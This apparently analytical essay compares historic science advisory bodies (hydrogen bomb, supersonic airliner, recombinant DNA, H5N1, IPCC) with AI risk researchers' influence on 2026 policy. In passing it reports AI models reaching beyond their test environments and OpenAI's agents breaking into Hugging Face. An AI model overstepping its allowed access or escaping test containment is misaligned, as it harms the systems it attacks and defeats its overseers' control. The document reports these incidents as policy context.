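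Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had privately written that the government should not subsidise the airliner. A year later he told a congressman, "I am a soldier", and said he would support the president's decision. He also objected in a letter to the suggestion that Garwin's secret report was "highly critical", although the report had recommended ending the project. Yet in 1949 he had signed the majority's statement against the hydrogen bomb. Despite his loyalty, DuBridge was replaced in September 1970 by Edward David, who campaigned more actively for the airliner.

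Garwin, by contrast, testified before congressional committees, which invited him after DuBridge mentioned the report in public. He told them that the airliner would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once, and then lobbied its supporters in Congress one by one. In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against further money, and a few months later both houses ended the project, on which the government had spent nearly a billion dollars.

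*The Supersonic Transport* gives William Shurcliff, rather than Garwin, most of the credit for keeping supersonic transports from flying over the United States. Shurcliff ran a campaign from his home using public information. The paper also attributes the final votes mainly to competing demands on the budget. Garwin's government work made people listen to him, but his advice had failed to persuade the president. It had an effect only after he took it to Congress, which could refuse to fund the aircraft.

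Nixon abolished the White House science office in 1973, and the committee disappeared with it. His official explanation, in the U.S. Code (2010), was that government departments and the National Science Foundation could now do the work. But officials in the next administration thought the office had become an advocate for scientists' own interests and often criticised the president. The airliner was one of several disputes, and some of the committee's scientists had also publicly opposed Nixon's missile defence plans. In 1976 Congress passed a law creating a new White House science office, which still exists.

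### Biologists and binding rules

The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 are the most encouraging precedent for AI risk researchers. Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues feared that combining DNA from different organisms might produce a bacterium that spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In a letter to *Science*, they asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, to set up a safety committee.

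The NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. Its members included David Hogness, who had signed Berg's letter and led the group that wrote the first draft of the rules. Roy Curtiss, another worried member, spent much of the next year breeding a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on the general approach, which was to require more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria for experiments that might be more dangerous.

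The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and set four levels of containment for the rest. Any institution that broke them could lose its NIH money, a loss few American universities could afford. In 1981 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, lost part of his federal funding after he used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without approval.

The committee relaxed most of the restrictions over the following years, as experiments continued without the accidents people had feared. Some of the scientists who had raised the alarm supported this and came to think they had exaggerated the danger. They were only modestly successful at predicting the danger but much more successful as advisers, since a funding agency had accepted delays to its own research because of their warning. The NIH replaced the committee in 2019, but the guidelines still apply.

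The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a later board on biology, had a harder time. The government created it in 2004, after letters containing anthrax had killed five Americans. In 2011 it reviewed two studies, one from the Netherlands and one from Wisconsin, in which scientists had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The NIH had funded both studies.

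In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government agreed and passed the request to the journals. The following March, after looking at revised versions, the board voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

The board had some good reasons to reverse itself. The revised papers made clear that the ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air, and officials argued that the details would help countries watch for dangerous mutations. Nobody had found a practical and legal way to share the missing details only with scientists who needed them. But one of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. In 2014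 the NIH replaced eleven of the board's members at once.

The board had more effect on funding rules than on the two papers. On the day the March meeting began, the government issued a policy that required agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. The policy's term "dual use research of concern" and its list of worrying experiments closely followed a framework the board had proposed in 2007. Officials did not act on that advice until an event five years later made them want it.

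### The climate panel

Two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Governments nominate its authors, who mostly keep their university jobs and are not paid for the work. Like the international panels on AI, the IPCC assesses research and does not recommend policies. American officials had favoured a panel under government control, probably in part because a smaller group of scientists had started proposing emissions targets.

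One report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change led fairly directly to a law. At the Paris summit in 2015, governments asked the panel to study what it would take to limit global warming to 1.5°C. The panel reported in October 2018 that global net carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach zero by about 2050. A week later the British government asked its statutory adviser, the Committee on Climate Change, whether to change the national emissions target. The committee recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019.

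The panel did not recommend that target to Britain, and campaigners were demanding an even earlier one. Still, ministers had asked for advice because of the panel's result, and the British decision used that result. This influence depended on a national body that could turn a scientific finding into a proposal for legislation. Most countries had no such body, and global emissions kept rising.

An attempt to make the panel less outspoken also failed. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether the panel's chair, Robert Watson, could be replaced. The American government stopped supporting him, and in 2002 he lost the panel's election to Rajendra Pachauri, whom Al Gore dismissed as the candidate for delay. Pachauri became just as outspoken as Watson, and the panel attributed recent warming to humans more confidently in its 2007 report than in its previous one.

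### Marks on the six tests

The table omits the 1945 panel because the panel lasted only a few months. "Biosecurity board" means the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers.

| Test | General Advisory Committee | President's Science Advisory Committee | Recombinant DNA committee | Biosecurity board | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal powers | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
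| Origin of the appointment | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Costly advice | Not met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | No evidence |
| Trace | Not met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Survival | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Successor | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |

Formal powers do not distinguish these cases, because every body had some staff or a line to someone senior, and none had a large budget and complete freedom to publish. How long a body lasted is also a poor guide to its influence. The General Advisory Committee lasted for decades after losing its most important argument, while the President's Science Advisory Committee helped to bring about a halt in nuclear testing and lasted only 16 years.

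The General Advisory Committee's mark for trace covers only its advice on the hydrogen bomb. The government did expand production of ordinary atomic weapons, as the committee wanted, but the military was asking for the same thing.

### What the lasting cases had in common

The recombinant DNA committee did best because the NIH could put its advice into every grant. Laboratories could follow the rules without agreeing with Berg's letter, and the rules stayed in force after officials had stopped thinking about it. Britain's climate target and the review of dangerous biology also had support from law or public money. The General Advisory Committee had a statute too, but it guaranteed only that someone would give advice, not that the government would follow it.

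Having a second source of support also helped. Garwin could go to Congress when Nixon rejected his report, and Watson's removal did not silence a panel that answered to well over a hundred governments. Oppenheimer had no such alternative, because his advice was secret and the members of Congress most interested in the subject wanted the bomb even more than the president did.

Scientists' influence also depended on whether officials had already made up their minds. The NIH had no policy on recombinant DNA in 1974, and Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about nuclear tests in 1958. But the Interim Committee had recommended using the atomic bomb two weeks before its Scientific Panel submitted its written advice. By 1969 the supersonic airliner had a contractor, a workforce and the support of two powerful senators, and stopping it took a national campaign.

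The H5N1 papers are a counterexample, because the biosecurity board had all three advantages. The government had funded the research, the health department and the journals took the board seriously, and no rule yet covered such papers. Yet the board's recommendation to withhold details lasted about three months. It may have failed because it was so hard to carry out. Nobody in 2012 could say who should receive the withheld details. The 1976 guidelines were easier to follow, because biologists could see from them which laboratory they needed.

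The test halt is an exception in the other direction. The scientists who advised Eisenhower had one patron and no law or budget behind their advice, but the halt lasted almost three years and prepared the way for a treaty. Advisers can evidently shape policy without a law or budget if the president is undecided and trusts them.

These patterns are suggestive at best. They come from a few famous cases, and anyone who already knows which cases succeeded can easily find something they have in common. Historians have also paid less attention to committees whose advice officials quietly accepted or ignored.

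### How AI differs

The American government owned its nuclear weapons and paid for the supersonic airliner, and the NIH funded much of the country's research on recombinant DNA. Both could stop or change the work by withholding money. AI institutes, however, mostly test products that private companies developed with their own money. If an evaluator in London or Washington finds a serious danger, the government has to persuade the company to act or find a law that applies. The EU has such a law, so the experts working with its AI Office are in a position closer to that of the biologists who advised the NIH in 1976.

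The biologists' rules had the same weakness, since companies that took no NIH funding did not have to follow them. In the late 1970s, Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to industry but passed none. Most companies complied voluntarily, partly to reassure the public and their insurers, and the dangers turned out to be smaller than people had feared. AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate, but nobody can count on the dangers of AI also turning out to be smaller than feared.

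Berg and his colleagues were also asking for restraint in their own field. Several of them would have done the experiments they wanted to postpone, so they could begin the pause themselves, whereas AI risk researchers in government usually want restraint from former employers or from companies they have never worked for. Berg's group could also expect the pause to produce better evidence before the work resumed, but an AI institute may still be studying one model when the developer releases the next.

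In 1949, nearly everyone who understood the hydrogen bomb worked for the American government or its contractors, and officials decided who could see the secrets. Losing his clearance cut Oppenheimer off from the work. Today, most people who can test frontier AI models work outside government, so an evaluator who falls out with a minister can continue the work at a company or non-profit. That makes it safer for researchers to give unwelcome advice, but it also makes it harder for a government to keep them.

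The companies now control much of the information, too. Truman could order any weapons laboratory to answer a question, whereas the British institute needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. A government could make testing access a condition of public contracts, as the NIH attached conditions to its grants. But the NIH's threat could work only because universities needed the money, and a developer with enough private customers could turn the contract down.

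## Does AI risk concern shape policy where its researchers hold no post?

Concern about AI risk shaped American policy in 2026, although AI risk researchers had no visible part in the main decisions. The federal government began asking companies to let it test frontier models before release, and six companies promised outside audits. These changes were mostly due to company leaders, security officials and a run of alarming incidents, so counting appointments alone would have missed the influence of concern about AI risk.

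The AI risk researcher Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety at CAISI in July, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But Transformer described the center as sidelined. It had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, yet people closer to the president decided which models companies could release, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. In documents on their newest models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

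### The June executive order

Trump's AI safety order began with Anthropic's announcement in April that it would hold Mythos back, which alarmed officials in Washington, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The White House then drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with the most capable models before their release.

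Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled that day. David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning to warn that it would slow innovation, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. *The Washington Post* reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. Musk and Meta said the conversations took place only after Trump had backed out. On 2 June Trump signed a version that cut the review to 30 days.

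Sacks attributed the plan to AI risk researchers or people like them, saying that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy in Washington. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that he also dismissed the draft as just something doomers wanted, but The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* attributes that remark to an unnamed official. Neither account names a doomer who worked on the draft. The officials who briefed Sacks on it were Michael Kratsios, Sean Cairncross and the White House staff secretary, Will Scharf, none of whom is an AI risk researcher.

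The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government early access to those models. The order rules out compulsory licensing. It does not mention CAISI, although officials must consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST.

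AI risk researchers had argued for years that governments should test models before release, and the order moved towards that approach. It moved much less towards their concerns about what to test for, because the tests cover hacking but not loss of control. Concern about criminals breaking into banks could alone have led to the same order, and the Treasury consulted banks while developing it, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

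The researchers may still have influenced the order indirectly, through Anthropic. Dario Amodei worked on AI safety before he co-founded the company, and its practice of basing release decisions on a model's dangerous capabilities comes from the same thinking as Christiano's work on responsible scaling policies. A company without that history might have released Mythos, or said less about why it was withholding it. But any company would fear lawsuits if its model helped people steal from a bank.

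The administration soon went well beyond voluntary testing. De Mooy (2026) recounts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that it used export controls to ban Anthropic's models in June, and that OpenAI had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic", but the delay to OpenAI's model suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only reason. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic models days before the ban, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. Transformer nevertheless concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

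CAISI's staff could have influenced the testing programme more than the public can see. The administration finished the programme's rules in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials designing new tests had an obvious reason to ask the center's experienced staff for help. But if Christiano or his colleagues wrote some of the classified tests, they were most likely supplying expertise for an aim the White House already had.

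### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Zuckerberg initiated. He sat next to the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). He then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped to bring in other companies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) gives this account, relying on an anonymous source for the dinner's role. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

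The accord has less force than the June order but deals more directly with what AI risk researchers fear. The companies promised to monitor their models' alignment during training and to make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. They also promised an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The wording on hacking followed disclosures by three signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about models that had reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, executives could see why such a promise might be useful without having read any alignment research.

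Zuckerberg may also have hoped that mild rules written by the industry would prevent stricter ones. The accord contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The accord's text does allow that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

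The accord sets no limit on the speed of frontier development, although Amodei wanted it to slow down. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also urged the government in an open letter to "deliberately pace" it, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). The companies did agree, when they met the Super Intelligence Force in December, to hire auditors by the end of the year. Their board committees will aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

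### State laws and bills in Congress

States have gone further than the federal government, with measures such as New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The RAISE Act is the best example of AI risk researchers affecting policy without holding a post. State legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly supported it. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It still requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

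Nobody has shown that Hinton's or Bengio's support won any votes. But the Act is about catastrophic harm, its sponsors took up the subject a year before the Hugging Face attack, and no AI risk researcher is known to have held a post in the state's government.

| Measure | Company leaders | Employees | Outside scientists | Legislators | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | OpenAI backed the draft; others wanted a shorter review | No known part | No known part | No known part | Anthropic's announcement about Mythos |
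| September accord | Zuckerberg drafted it and Huang found support | Wanted a slower pace, which it omits | No known part | Johnson discussed regulation with Zuckerberg | Models escaped from tests |
| RAISE Act | Many lobbied against it | No known part | Hinton and Bengio backed it | Bores and Gounardes sponsored it | No single incident |

Hinton has also briefed members of Congress, where bills now contain ideas that few legislators would have considered in 2023. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, has sponsors from both parties. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go further by pausing advanced AI development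 and banning superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Bengio called for a similar ban in October 2025.

None of these bills has passed, and their sponsors have electoral reasons for introducing them. In one exit poll from November's midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than AI takeover. Still, legislators who want to respond to public anger about AI need proposals to put in their bills, and AI risk researchers have been writing suitable ones for years. The SAFE AI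 Act's limits on automated AI research probably come more from these researchers' work than from voters' demands.

### Canada

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which its supporters launched at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. Three days earlier, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, had gathered ministers from like-minded countries to discuss AI safety, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*. In June, Canada and the UK had joined their partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance in urging organisations to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

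In March 2025 the Canadian government named Bengio, an AI risk researcher, to chair an advisory group on safe and secure AI. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, founded in late 2024, is a more ordinary scientific body. Two academics took charge of its research programme, and neither was best known for warning about catastrophe. Catherine Régis is a law professor, and Nicolas Papernot studies the security and privacy of machine learning.

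The order of events makes it doubtful that Bengio's appointment led Carney to sign. Solomon took office two months after Bengio's appointment and soon said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. If Bengio persuaded the government, it took him well over a year, and by then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and several allies were calling for action. His advice may have led Carney to sign sooner, but Canada had little to lose by signing, since it has no frontier AI company on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic.

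### China

Some Chinese scientists who warn about catastrophic risk are close to the state. Yi Zeng belongs to the national expert committee on AI governance and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which the city government supports. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chairs the committee. In 2024 he and the computer scientist Andrew Yao co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio and Hinton, which warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Xue does not strictly meet the definition of an AI risk researcher, because he had chaired the committee since 2019.

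Chinese policy has moved in a similar direction. A national standards committee published a voluntary AI safety framework in 2024 that mentioned the possibility of AI escaping human control, and the September 2025 version gave the danger more attention. The drafters have not explained whose advice they followed, and Chinese officials seldom describe such debates in public. The Communist Party also has its own reasons to want AI that people can control, since a chatbot that its operators can't control may also produce content that the censors forbid. The scientists clearly have standing, but outsiders can't tell whether they changed a decision.

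### Appointments and policy movement

In the table, policy "moved" if a government adopted a new commitment, guideline, research programme or rule aimed at catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The United States appears three times because its policy changed direction.

| | Policy moved | Policy did not move, or moved back |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk researcher in a government role | Britain since 2023; the EU; Canada; China; the United States in 2024 | The United States in 2025 |
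| None, or none close to decisions | New York; the United States in 2026 | Britain before 2023 |

Policy moved in five of the six cases with an appointment and in two of the three without one. The difference is small and depends on debatable choices about how to classify the cases. If Christiano's post at CAISI counts as a government role in 2026, as it did in 2025, the last American case joins those with an appointment, and the shares become six of seven and one of two. If only binding duties for developers count as movement, policy moved only in the EU and New York, or in one of the six cases with an appointment and one of the three without.

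The cases are also not independent. The same models and incidents alarmed officials in Washington, London and Ottawa within a few months, and Andy Burnham's warning in November came after all of them. The selection is skewed because people study countries where something happened. Dozens of governments have neither appointed an AI risk researcher nor done much about catastrophic risk, and including them all would make appointments look like a much better predictor of policy. Many of them have no frontier developers and few AI specialists, which could explain both the missing appointments and the missing policy.

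Comparing one country at different times avoids some of these problems. In 2025 Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules, and in 2026 he asked companies to submit their models for testing. Christiano apparently held a post at the American institute throughout both years, so his presence cannot by itself explain the change. Mythos is a much likelier explanation, because the model was not yet publicly known when Trump revoked the rules, and officials cited the danger it posed when they wrote the new order.
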